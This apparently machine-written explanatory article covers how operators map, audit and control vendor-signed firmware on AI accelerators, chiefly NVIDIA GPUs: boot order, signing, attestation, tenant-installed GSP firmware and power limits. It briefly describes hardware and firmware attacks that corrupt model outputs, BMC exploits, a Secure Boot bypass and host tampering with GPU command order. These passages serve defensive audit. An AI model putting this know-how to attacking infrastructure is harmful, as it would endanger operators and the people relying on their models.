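# Operator control and audit of vendor firmware on AI accelerators

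## What accelerator firmware is and who depends on it

Firmware is software that runs on small processors inside a device and manages the device. An AI accelerator is a chip for AI arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and it cannot work without firmware. The firmware starts the chip, sets its clock speeds and voltages, enforces limits on power and temperature, and helps share the chip's capacity among programs and customers. The vendor, the company that designs the accelerator, writes most of this firmware, signs it so that the chip will run only the vendor's firmware, and keeps most of the source code secret. The operator, the organisation that runs the accelerators in a data centre, therefore relies on decisions that it did not make, in code that it mostly cannot read. The operator can learn about and influence some kinds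 of decisions much more than others.

### Where firmware sits

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), describes firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. The VBIOS, which a GPU stores in its own flash memory and uses from power-on, fits this description. The description fits less well for the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), a processor inside NVIDIA GPUs that handles initialisation and resource management. According to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of NVIDIA's driver manual, this firmware consists of files on the server's disk that NVIDIA distributes with the driver. An operator that updates the driver therefore also changes the firmware, even if it didn't intend to.

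The driver is the part of the server's operating system that passes work to the GPU. It runs on the server's main processor, the CPU, and used to manage the GPU directly by writing to control registers, the small memory cells whose contents set what each part of the chip does. The driver now sends higher-level commands to the GSP, which turns them into register settings, according to a talk by NVIDIA vice-president Frans Sijstermans summarised in RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025).

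NVIDIA gives speed as a reason for the move, since the GSP can reach the GPU's internals with less delay. The move also affects what outsiders can inspect. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, but Open-IOV's public wiki page *GPU Firmware* notes that the core of the resource manager, once part of NVIDIA's proprietary driver, now runs on the GSP. Many of the open driver's management requests therefore go to a closed program.

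AI developers work with the layers above the driver. Cisco's setup guide for one of its GPU servers lists an operating system, the NVIDIA driver, the CUDA toolkit for programming the GPUs and a library for communication between GPUs, each with its own version number. The network card and disks have firmware with version numbers too, and Cisco warns that compatibility between firmware and drivers can change. A language model runs on top of these layers, and its developers rarely have reason to look below CUDA.

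A GPU needs several small processors because it has many functions to manage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* lists computing resources, power, displays and security among them, and puts the number of controllers at 10 to 40 per NVIDIA chip, depending on the chip's complexity. NVIDIA has more than 30 distinct control programs for these processors, and the GSP alone has access to everything in the GPU. Other vendors divide the work similarly. On AMD's GPUs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Core Driver Infrastructure*, one processor checks and loads the firmware of the others, a second manages power, and scheduling firmware switches between queues of work. Even Linux driver developers have had trouble with the scheduling firmware. Rodrigo Siqueira, who wrote an introduction to it, called it important firmware that "lacks some essential documentation"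 in the note to *Documentation/gpu*.

### One rented server and the parties around it

Suppose an AI company rents a DGX B200, an NVIDIA-branded server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists the server's firmware, and the table gives a selection.

| Component | What it does | Firmware version |
|---|---|---|
| GPU (VBIOS) | Starts the GPU | 97.00.FA.00.09 |
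| NVSwitch | Connects the GPUs with one another | 35.2014.5112 |
| Baseboard management controller | Manages the server from outside its operating system | 26.06.24 |
| System BIOS | Starts the server's CPUs | 1.8.0 |
| PCIe switches (Broadcom) | Connect CPUs, GPUs and other devices | 0.0.7 and 1.0.7 |
| Retimers on the GPU tray (Astera Labs) | Refresh signals on those connections | 2.20.20 |
| Network adapter (Intel) | Connects the server to the network | 4.50 |

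The list also has entries for power supplies from Delta and disks from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. It has no entry for GSP firmware, presumably because that comes with the driver, so an operator that treated the list as a full inventory would miss the program that manages the GPU's resources.

NVIDIA is both the vendor and the server maker in this case. Often a different company builds the server, and the GPU firmware then reaches the operator through that company. Dell, for example, packages NVIDIA's firmware for the board that carries the GPUs and installs it through Dell's own management controller. Updates can fail where the two companies' systems interact. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* describes an update that fails because the controller does not list the GPU board while the server is off.

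The operator is usually a large cloud company. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of Google's capacity consists of TPUs that it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Google is both vendor and operator of those chips, so its customers are the ones who face the problem of closed firmware.

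A customer who rents accelerators from an operator is a tenant. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use rented capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A tenant normally sees even less of the firmware than the operator does. Cloud companies also reassign servers to new customers when a rental ends, and Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, points out that malicious code that survives the handover puts the next customer at risk. Governments also have an interest in the firmware, above all the US government, which limits the countries and buyers to which vendors may export advanced accelerators.

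### Signing, secure boot and the root of trust

For accelerators, signed firmware is firmware that the device runs only if it carries a valid signature from the vendor. To create the signature, the vendor computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and processes it with a secret key. The device can check the signature but does not hold the secret key. If anyone changes even one bit of the file, the fingerprint no longer matches the signature and the device does not run the file.

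Secure boot applies this check in sequence as a machine starts. The first component checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and each later stage is checked in the same way, up to the operating system. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes this sequence for servers. The hardware and fixed code that begin the sequence form the root of trust, which one definition in NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* describes as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". If the root of trust is faulty, every later check may be worthless, and none of them will reveal the fault.

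Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University traced part of this sequence on NVIDIA's H100 GPU in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A security processor on the GPU starts first, through its own secure boot. The driver then sends the security processor two files for the GSP, both signed by NVIDIA. The security processor checks the signatures before starting the GSP's resource manager. The researchers pieced together much of their account from patents, talks and intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU, because NVIDIA leaves many details undocumented.

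Signing protects the operator from firmware that an outsider has altered. It also prevents the operator from repairing a fault itself, since the operator cannot sign the repaired file. The operator does have a say over installation. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* describes a division of roles in which the manufacturer authenticates an update and the owner of the device authorises it.

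### Out-of-band management, baseline and attestation

The operator can install updates from the server's operating system or out-of-band, through the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is a small computer with its own network connection that manages the server independently of the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* describes both routes and explains that newly installed GPU firmware takes effect only after the server restarts. Some other components need a complete loss of power, for which a technician may have to unplug the power cables.

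A BMC works even when the server is off, which makes it useful to both administrators and attackers. NVIDIA reports in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* that its security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from data centres and wrote nine working exploits.

To notice an unwanted change, an operator needs a baseline, which is a record of the approved firmware versions and settings for each device. NIST's *baseline configuration* entry also requires that people have formally reviewed and agreed on the baseline, and that it can change only through change control, the procedure for identifying, testing, approving, applying and recording a change.

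Attestation is a signed report from a device stating which firmware it has loaded. Somebody then compares the report with reference values, the published measurements that a genuine version should produce. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, says that such a procedure can show a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". For a closed accelerator, the vendor usually supplies the reference values, in which case "good" means that the firmware matches what the vendor released.

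### Genuine, free of defects, and in the operator's interest

Discussions of firmware security often conflate whether the firmware is genuine, whether it is free of defects, and whether it serves the operator's interests. A valid signature is evidence only that the firmware is genuine, and only if the vendor has kept its signing key secret.

Genuine firmware can still have security flaws. For years, manufacturers shipped genuine firmware containing an error from EDK II, the open-source code on which most of them base their computers' start-up firmware. In 2026, AI models at Google and at Anthropic independently found the error in the part that lets a machine start over a network, and both companies traced it to April 2008. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that Google's engineers used it to start an unsigned operating system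 with Secure Boot still on. An attacker needs network access to the machine while it starts and, to do more than crash it, detailed knowledge of its firmware. Nobody has reported a real attack. A corrected version of the code exists, but each manufacturer has to build it into its own products, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years*, advises operators to track the fixes for each server model. The error lasted this long in code that anyone could read, and accelerator firmware has far fewer readers.

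Firmware can also harm the operator when it is genuine and works exactly as the vendor intended. For example, a vendor might lower a GPU's maximum clock speed in an update to reduce warranty claims. The update would have a valid signature and no bugs, but the operator would lose computing capacity that it paid for.

Sometimes the conflict is deliberate, for good reason. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which Gu and colleagues studied, protects a tenant's data from whoever controls the server, including the operator's own administrators. The design treats an operator who replaces the VBIOS or reaches the GPU through the BMC as a possible attacker. A tenant with secret data will want this protection. An operator who wants to see what its machines are doing may not want it, and a government that wants to enforce export rules may have a third preference. Any assessment of whether firmware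 is "trustworthy" therefore needs to specify for whom and for what.

### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

NVIDIA's chips make up most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so much AI work depends on one company's firmware. A fault at this level can also affect the answers people get from AI. CNN reported on research in which attacks on the underlying hardware did this (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) described a demonstration with NVIDIA of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without conventional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells products against such attacks, and a demonstration is not evidence that they are common, but NVIDIA's participation makes the possibility hard to dismiss. In a related attack that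 did not involve firmware, University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in a GPU's memory (Osborne, 2026, *AI's hidden attack surface*).

Electricity is the other reason, because firmware enforces each accelerator's power limit. The same signed file can run on every GPU of a given model, so an error in it could change the load of a whole site at once, which concerns the grid as well as the operator. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By June, Network World was reporting talks between OpenAI and the developers of a proposed campus in Ohio that would reach 10 gigawatts on its own. The International Energy Agency found in *Data centre electricity use surged in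 2025* that data centre demand rose 17% that year, against 3% for electricity as a whole. Enlit, an energy industry publication, gives the agency's figure for AI-focused centres as 50%. The agency also says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a single rack of servers could have the peak demand of 65 households by 2027.

Other industries have faced a version of this problem for much longer. Power companies and chemical plants run industrial controllers with closed firmware, and a wrong command to one of them can damage equipment or injure people. Telephone companies run closed routers and radio equipment, and remote misuse could expose or cut off the traffic of millions of customers. Neither industry could wait for its suppliers to publish their code, so both had to develop ways to control changes and check equipment they could not fully inspect. For critical infrastructure,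 Birkholz and colleagues suggest that equipment could accept commands only from devices that have passed attestation. They also describe a large telephone-company router in which each module reports on its own firmware and a main module passes the reports on. An eight-GPU server poses much the same problem because it contains many devices from many makers, and the operator has to judge the whole server from what each device reports.

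## Find which processor and which signed image makes each decision

An operator that wants to influence a decision, such as how fast a chip may run or whose work it does next, first has to find the processor that makes it. For each processor, the operator then records the image it runs (the exact firmware file the device loads), who signs that image, and how a new version reaches the device. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the best worked example because they are so common. The relevant generations are Ampere (which includes the A100), Hopper (H100 and H200) and Blackwell (B200). Much of the public documentation describes Ampere, so operators of newer chips have to confirm some details with NVIDIA.

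### The processors on and around the GPU

On boards with an external root of trust, a separate chip beside the GPU, that chip starts first. Gu and colleagues identify it as the CEC1736, a controller made by Microchip. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically...*, gives more detail, and the researchers attribute its answers to an NVIDIA engineer. The external chip controls the board's flash memory and updates to it. NVIDIA issues the certificates that identify these chips and does not support certificates from anyone else, so an operator cannot replace the root identity with its own.

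The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the root of trust inside the GPU. It starts from a boot ROM, code that NVIDIA builds into the chip and nobody can change afterwards. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own secure boot before the server loads a driver. Zhi Wang submitted that description to the kernel project in June 2026, in the patch *gpu: nova-core: add FSP and PRC protocol documentation*, years after operators started running H100s.

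The GSP runs the resource manager (GSP-RM) and takes commands only from the NVIDIA kernel driver. SEC2, a second security processor, also accepts work from the part of CUDA that runs outside the kernel. In confidential computing mode, SEC2 checks and decrypts incoming data and wipes GPU memory that a program has released. Another small controller, the PMU, handles power management.

The VBIOS is a container in flash memory that holds programs for several processors, although lists of processors often include it as one. On Ampere, one of these programs, FWSEC (short for "firmware security"), runs on the GSP after a reset and then loads another program onto the PMU to set up the device. An operator that records only a single VBIOS version therefore has one number for code that runs on at least two processors.

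### Boot order, and who checks whom

On a Hopper GPU, the kernel documentation and the account by Gu and colleagues together give this order:

1. The external root of trust starts, if the board has one, and checks the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware again, and the FSP starts.
3. The driver takes two files from its own package, a small first-stage file called the FMC and the much larger GSP-RM, and puts them in the server's memory.
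4. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the FMC, its fingerprint, a signature and a public key for checking the signature.
5. The FSP copies the FMC, checks it and starts it.
6. The FMC copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.

The FSP thus checks only the first file directly and relies on the FMC to check GSP-RM. In step 4, the driver supplies both the signature and the key that verifies it. Anyone can make a matching pair, so the check is useful only if the FSP also confirms that the key is NVIDIA's, presumably by comparing it with a fingerprint fixed in the chip. An operator should ask NVIDIA to confirm how this works, because the whole chain depends on it.

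Ampere uses a different boot sequence, in which hardware in SEC2 checks Booter, a program that runs on SEC2, and Booter checks and starts GSP-RM on the GSP. The driver has to coordinate more steps and extract some of the code from the VBIOS.

The sources differ on whether SEC2 helps start the GSP on newer chips. The forum answer places SEC2 last in the chain, after the GSP, and the Linux kernel documentation likewise describes no role for it in starting the GSP on Hopper or Blackwell. However, Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver suggesting that from Blackwell onwards SEC2 can start the GSP too. Both could be right, because the kernel documentation describes nova-core, a newer open-source driver that may use only one of two available routes. Operators can check the published source of NVIDIA's driver to see which route their version takes.

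### Privilege levels and the protected power data

NVIDIA's GPUs contain small controllers called Falcons, which can run code at three privilege levels. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes them for Ampere and earlier chips and notes that the description should mostly apply to later ones.

Heavy-secure code is the most trusted and has access to "pretty much everything on the chip". The hardware checks its signature before running it. Light-secure code has less access, and non-secure code has the least. The server's CPU normally cannot start code at either of these lower levels. A heavy-secure program has to load it, and if the code is signed, that program checks the signature.

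What the GSP can access at a given moment depends on the program it is running, although the processor itself may have access to everything in the GPU, as the first section reported. On Ampere, the GSP runs FWSEC at the heavy-secure level and later runs GSP-RM, which runs only at the light-secure level. It then switches briefly to a heavy-secure program that loads software onto SEC2 before returning to GSP-RM. A useful map therefore records when each image runs as well as where.

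The levels matter most for power. During start-up, FWSEC, which is in the VBIOS according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, sets up a write-protected memory region called WPR2. This region holds data that the GPU needs for power management. Once it is set up, only heavy-secure code can access it, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Reads are blocked as well as writes, so the driver, the operator's monitoring software on the CPU and, on Ampere, GSP-RM cannot read the region.

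An operator cannot read the protected data by writing its own heavy-secure program, because the hardware would reject a program without NVIDIA's signature. The operator has to rely on the power readings and settings that the firmware exposes. FWSEC comes with the VBIOS, so a VBIOS update might change the protected data, and the operator should measure power behaviour again afterwards.

This account of WPR2 covers chips up to Ampere. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver's message to the FSP still includes the position and size of a region for the same firmware service, so these chips probably have something similar to WPR2. NVIDIA would have to confirm whether the access rule is identical.

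### How firmware reaches the GPU

When the server arrives, flash memory already holds some of the firmware, including the VBIOS and firmware that the external root of trust checks at power-on. This firmware stays in place when the operator reinstalls the operating system.

The operator updates this firmware using a management bundle of packages for the whole server. The July 2026 bundle in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* contains one package for the motherboard, one for the tray that carries the GPUs and one for other components. On the GPU tray, the VBIOS, the external root of trust, the connecting switches and the tray's management controller (the HMC) each have their own version. The motherboard's external roots of trust have a different version from those on the GPU tray, so an inventory with a single line for "root of trust" would be wrong.

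According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, new firmware for some components, including the external root of trust, takes effect only after a complete loss of mains power. A server can therefore have the new version in flash while still running the old one.

One update command can change the firmware of several processors. According to Lenovo's instructions, updating the HMC on the compute trays of the GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized NVIDIA system, automatically updates the CPU and GPU firmware too. Anyone who approves an HMC update there is therefore also approving new GPU firmware. The DGX B200, however, has separate packages for the motherboard tray and the GPU tray. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* also requires GPU trays with older VBIOS versions to be updated to an intermediate version first.

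By contrast, GSP firmware comes in the driver package. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that its files are named after the GPU generation they support, such as `gsp_tu10x.bin`. The driver loads them each time it starts the GPU. The firmware has the same version number as the driver, and the command `nvidia-smi -q` prints that number, or "N/A" if the GSP firmware is off.

NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* describes a setting that turns GSP firmware off. NVIDIA supplies its kernel driver in an open and a proprietary form, and it lists the inability to disable GSP firmware as a known issue with the open one. Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open driver, so an operator that moves to Blackwell can read the kernel driver but can no longer choose to run without the closed GSP firmware.

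Two GPUs with identical firmware can behave differently because their stored settings differ. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have such settings, called knobs, for memory error correction, confidential computing, the links between GPUs and the sharing of one GPU among virtual machines. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each knob has a current value and a stored value that takes effect at the next start. A GPU's behaviour can therefore change at a restart without new firmware, so a map of images has to include both values of each setting.

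### When the tenant supplies the GSP firmware

Cloud operators usually give each customer a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. To give a customer a whole GPU, the operator can pass it through, assigning the physical GPU directly to that customer's virtual machine. Only the driver inside the virtual machine then has access to the GPU (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). GSP firmware comes with the driver, so the GPU gets this firmware from the customer's copy of the driver.

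On one server, Gu and colleagues gave a GPU to one virtual machine with driver 550.54.15 and to another with driver 570.86.15. The host's VBIOS stayed the same throughout. Each driver normally carries its own GSP firmware, so the choice of virtual machine would have determined which version the GPU ran. An operator who checked only the VBIOS would have seen no change.

Amazon's cloud works this way. A customer who rents a virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU needs an NVIDIA driver inside it. According to AWS's *NVIDIA drivers for your Amazon EC2 instance*, the customer can, depending on the type of machine, download a public driver, download one reserved for Amazon's customers, or start from a system image that already has one. For some older GPU types, AWS tells customers who use certain NVIDIA virtualisation software to switch off GSP firmware with a command they run themselves. On those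 machines, the tenant chooses the firmware version and also whether the GSP runs the firmware at all.

Control over firmware versions is therefore split among NVIDIA, the operator and the tenant. NVIDIA decides which versions exist, because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that tenants cannot get permanent administrative access to the GPU from inside their virtual machines, so the operator chooses the VBIOS and the other firmware in flash. The tenant, rather than the machine's owner, chooses among NVIDIA's signed GSP versions.

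The arrangement is harmless for most tenants, and even convenient, because they can match the driver to their software. It becomes a problem when a GSP version has a known flaw, because the operator can tell tenants to update but has no obvious technical way to make them. A malicious tenant might install an old version on purpose, if the GPU still accepts it. An operator should ask NVIDIA which old GSP versions each GPU model refuses to load.

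The operator has other ways to influence the GSP firmware version. It can make a system image with an approved driver the default, require minimum versions in the rental contract, or offer a managed service in which tenants submit work and the operator runs the operating system. Under a managed service the operator installs the driver, so it regains control of the GSP version, but the tenant loses some flexibility. The operator can also share a GPU among several virtual machines using NVIDIA's vGPU software. It then runs a program called the Virtual GPU Manager on the host, and each vGPU release pairs a version of the manager with specific guest drivers. For example, release 20.1 pairs manager 595.71.03 with Linux driver 595.71.05, according to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software R595 for VMware vSphere Release Notes*. The GSP firmware here presumably comes with the operator's software, though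 tenants still install their own drivers.

NVIDIA also limits which firmware versions an operator can choose. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA does not support downgrading GPU tray firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on Hopper systems that use confidential computing. Blocking old versions protects against known flaws, but an operator who dislikes an update may have no supported way to reverse it.

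### What outsiders have managed to learn

A study by Gu and colleagues, presented at MLSys 2026, shows how much an outside team can learn when it cannot read the firmware. The researchers watched the traffic around the firmware instead. They added logging to NVIDIA's open kernel drivers, replaced some software libraries with modified copies to observe the closed CUDA software, and checked the results against NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, and they passed one at a time through to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host cannot read it.

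The driver sends the GSP numbered commands. To interpret the numbers, the team extracted the codes of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit and added the names to their log, though they did not necessarily see every command in use. The names show what a driver can request, but not what GSP-RM does with a request, which requests it refuses, or what it does without being asked. An operator's engineers could still use the names to log commands on a test server before and after an update and look for differences.

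In confidential mode, the driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the surrounding information readable in the server's memory. Someone who controls the host could track the commands and sometimes guess their type. They might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the markers that show which command comes next. The team reported its security findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the surrounding information too.

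The researchers also scanned the H100's control registers from the host. Their program read the entire 16-megabyte register window that the GPU exposes to the CPU, four bytes at a time, for about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

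In normal mode, roughly 333,000 register reads returned a value. In confidential mode, nearly all of those reads return zero because of a hardware firewall that NVIDIA built to keep the host away from a tenant's data. The firewall also removes most of the operator's direct view of the GPU. A zero can mean either that a register is hidden or that nothing is there.

The researchers could not tell whether any of the remaining 1,042 fields are dangerous, because NVIDIA does not publish what each register does. They called on the company to explain these fields. NVIDIA says that some registers have to stay accessible so that the host can manage the GPU, which is plausible. The scan also only read registers, so it does not show which of them the host could change or what would happen if it did.

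The team also could not see how the GSP hands over to SEC2 at start-up. It remained unclear which processor sets up confidential mode and produces the attestation report, since an NVIDIA talk names the FSP and the company's patents name SEC2. The researchers argue that the difference does not matter for security because both processors are inside the protected part of the GPU. That is reasonable for a tenant worried about outside attackers, but the difference matters more to an operator, who needs to know which firmware update could change the report. The largest gap was the handling of CUDA's data, about which the team could offer only informed speculation.

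### AMD, Intel, Google and Tenstorrent

Operators can do the same mapping for other vendors, though public documentation varies. The first section's description of how AMD divides work among processors gives a basic map similar to NVIDIA's. That description covers AMD's GPUs in general, so an operator of its Instinct data-centre line should ask AMD to confirm the details for each model.

In Intel's graphics processors, a single controller, the GuC, handles scheduling, power management and firmware checks, according to Open-IOV, which draws on an outside researcher's analysis. A boot ROM verifies the signature on the GuC's firmware and then starts it. All of that firmware runs with full privileges inside the controller, so a fault in the scheduling code could also affect power management. Intel's Gaudi AI accelerators have a different design, so operators need to map their processors and firmware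 separately.

Google's engineers can presumably look up which processor in a TPU makes a decision and who signs its firmware. A tenant does not manage the hardware, so it has little to map and depends on what Google agrees to disclose.

Tenstorrent, a smaller maker of AI chips, has gone furthest towards openness. It says it releases firmware for its Blackhole accelerator cards and embraces open-source development. The firmware runs on Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices. The Zephyr Project's *Infinitely Scalable Blackhole™ PCIe Boards* names two controllers. One, on the main chip, manages voltage, clock frequency and power. The other, a separate chip on the card, handles resets, fans, power limits and overheating. These are some of the decisions that operators of NVIDIA GPUs find hardest to inspect.

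Firmware described as "open-source" may still include binaries without published source, for example to set up memory or network links, and the card may reject firmware that its owner has built. An operator can check both points on a single test card by building the firmware from the published source, listing every prebuilt binary that goes into the build, comparing the result with Tenstorrent's official release, and trying to install its own build. Until someone has done this for the version in use, it is safe to say only that Tenstorrent publishes source for its main management firmware, not that all of its firmware is open.

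Publishing the source also leaves decisions with the vendor. Tom's Hardware reported that Tenstorrent was using a firmware update to cut its Blackhole p150 cards from 140 to 120 tensor cores, the units that do AI arithmetic. Customers had already bought these cards. Published source gives an owner a chance to find and understand such a change, but the owner can keep the old behaviour only if the card still accepts the old firmware or a version the owner has modified.

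### Why vendors sign and close firmware, and what operators can answer

Vendors have a strong argument for signing firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that cloud companies cannot vet everyone who rents a GPU, and that NVIDIA works with those companies to stop malicious tenants from physically damaging a GPU or leaving it unusable for the next tenant. A tenant who could install their own firmware might turn off temperature protection or leave behind a program to spy on the next tenant. A signature check prevents both, provided the signed firmware has no serious flaws.

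The operator can accept all of this and still object to the vendor holding the only key. The threat is the tenant, and the operator wants protection from the tenant too. A GPU could require two signatures, NVIDIA's to show that the firmware is genuine and the operator's to show that this version is approved for its data centre. That would build the division of roles from the first section into the chip and stop tenants from choosing the GSP version. However, operators would have to protect another key, and a tenant with secret data may not want the operator to have more influence over the firmware. Letting the operator block versions, but never admit one that NVIDIA has not signed, would address most of the tenant's concern.

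Preventing hardware damage is a good reason for voltage and temperature limits that nobody can override, but a weaker reason for closing the rest of the firmware. The same signed image may contain a limit that protects the chip and a scheduling rule that only reflects the vendor's preferences, and an operator cannot separate them. A vendor could publish which limits protect the hardware without revealing how it enforces them.

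Vendors keep source code closed to protect trade secrets. Signing doesn't require closed source, because reading the code doesn't let anyone forge the vendor's signature. But firmware reveals a good deal about how a chip works, and a vendor has reason to keep that from competitors. When NVIDIA published its kernel driver, the functions it had moved to the GSP stayed closed, in a file that was 39 megabytes in an early release, according to the blog threedots.ovh. An operator can answer that it only needs the code to be open to a reviewer bound to secrecy, not to the public.

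Operators have little bargaining power if they cannot buy elsewhere. In the comments under the Tom's Hardware report, one reader vowed to buy only hardware with open firmware, and another replied that the newest suitable CPU would be a seven-year-old IBM POWER9. The practical task for most operators is therefore to map closed firmware as accurately as they can and press the vendor on the gaps. The map below covers a Hopper GPU such as the H100 and uses Ampere documentation to fill some gaps. An operator should ask NVIDIA in writing about every point marked "probably" or "unclear", and repeat the exercise for each accelerator model it runs.

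| Decision | Processor | Image | Signer | Update route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the FSP's firmware may start | External root of trust, if present, and the FSP's boot ROM | Root-of-trust firmware; boot ROM | Probably NVIDIA for the firmware; the boot ROM is fixed in the chip | Management bundle, then loss of mains power; nobody can update the boot ROM |
| Whether GSP-RM may start | FSP, then GSP | FSP firmware, then FMC | NVIDIA | Flash for the FSP firmware; driver package for the FMC |
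| How to manage the GPU's resources | GSP | GSP-RM | NVIDIA | Driver package, which the tenant installs under pass-through |
| How to set up the device after a reset (Ampere) | GSP and PMU | FWSEC and the PMU's set-up program, both in the VBIOS | NVIDIA | Management bundle |
| Power and clock speeds during operation | PMU, probably with the GSP | Unclear | NVIDIA | Unclear; VBIOS and driver updates could both matter |
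| Whether confidential mode is on | FSP or SEC2 (sources differ) | A stored setting, read by signed firmware | NVIDIA for the firmware; the setting needs no new image | Operator's command, then a GPU reset |
| When to wipe freed memory in confidential mode | Driver on the CPU gives the order; SEC2 carries it out | Kernel driver; SEC2 firmware | NVIDIA for the SEC2 firmware | Driver package for the driver; unclear for SEC2 |

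## Set power and thermal limits and learn which ones the vendor fixes

Operators cannot see exactly which code manages a GPU's power and clock speeds, but they can influence both through settings the firmware accepts. NVIDIA decides which settings exist and the range of each. An operator therefore needs to know which limits it chose and which came with the chip.

### How a GPU stays within its limits

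A GPU's power draw changes with its workload. Sensors measure power and temperature, and the firmware compares the readings with its limits. While both are below their limits, the firmware can run the chip faster. When either rises too high, the firmware throttles the chip by lowering the clock frequency and usually the voltage. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to the frequency times the square of the voltage, so cutting both by 10% reduces that power by about 27% and slows the arithmetic by about 10% at most.

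NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, its command-line management tool, lists several reasons for throttling. In software power capping, a control algorithm lowers the clocks because the GPU has reached its limit on power draw. Software thermal slowdown begins above the maximum operating temperature. Overheating or an external signal, for example from the server's power supply, can trigger hardware slowdown, an emergency measure that cuts the core clocks by half or more. If the chip still gets hotter, it shuts down. "Software" in these names seems to include firmware, since *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (Narayanaswamy et al., 2025), a paper by NVIDIA engineers, describes firmware algorithms that enforce the power and temperature limits.

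The GPU records how long each cause has slowed it down, in microseconds. If thermal slowdown increases after a firmware update with the same workload and cooling, the update may have changed a limit. Some GPUs also report temperature as the number of degrees below their maximum operating temperature. An update that lowered the maximum would shrink this margin even if the chip were no hotter, so an operator should also record the absolute temperature where the GPU reports it.

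### What the operator can set

The settings fall into three groups by how much control the operator has over them. The table also has a row for values the operator can read but not change.

| Operator's control | Examples on recent NVIDIA GPUs | What NVIDIA decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sets freely | Whether power smoothing is on; which smoothing preset is active; which workload profiles to request | Which options exist |
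| Sets within a range | Power cap; GPU clock; target temperature, on some models; power floor for smoothing | The minimum and maximum |
| Reads but cannot set | Slowdown and shutdown temperatures; remaining life of the smoothing circuit | The value, or how the firmware calculates it |
| Neither sets nor reads | Some of the controls inside workload profiles; on chips up to Ampere, the protected power data | Everything |

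The operator can set very little freely, and even then it chooses from options NVIDIA provides. Narayanaswamy and colleagues write that NVIDIA cannot expose certain controls "for security or intellectual property reasons" and that users can reach them only by choosing a profile. The paper does not list these controls.

NVIDIA's manual lists an "EDPp multiplier" as a feature for system administrators but does not explain what it does. The manual also states that nvidia-smi cannot configure it. An operator should ask NVIDIA what the multiplier changes and who can set it.

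### Power caps and clock limits

An administrator can set a power cap with a single nvidia-smi command if the value is between the minimum and maximum that the GPU reports. The same range applies to caps set over the network. In an example from NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a GPU accepts caps from 200 to 1,000 W and rejects a request for 50 W with an error message. Modules that combine a GPU with a CPU also have their own cap.

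A module's cap returns to its default when the driver unloads, according to the nvidia-smi manual. Under passthrough, the driver is in the tenant's virtual machine, so shutting that machine down could remove a cap set there. Operators should reapply their caps every time the driver loads and then read them back.

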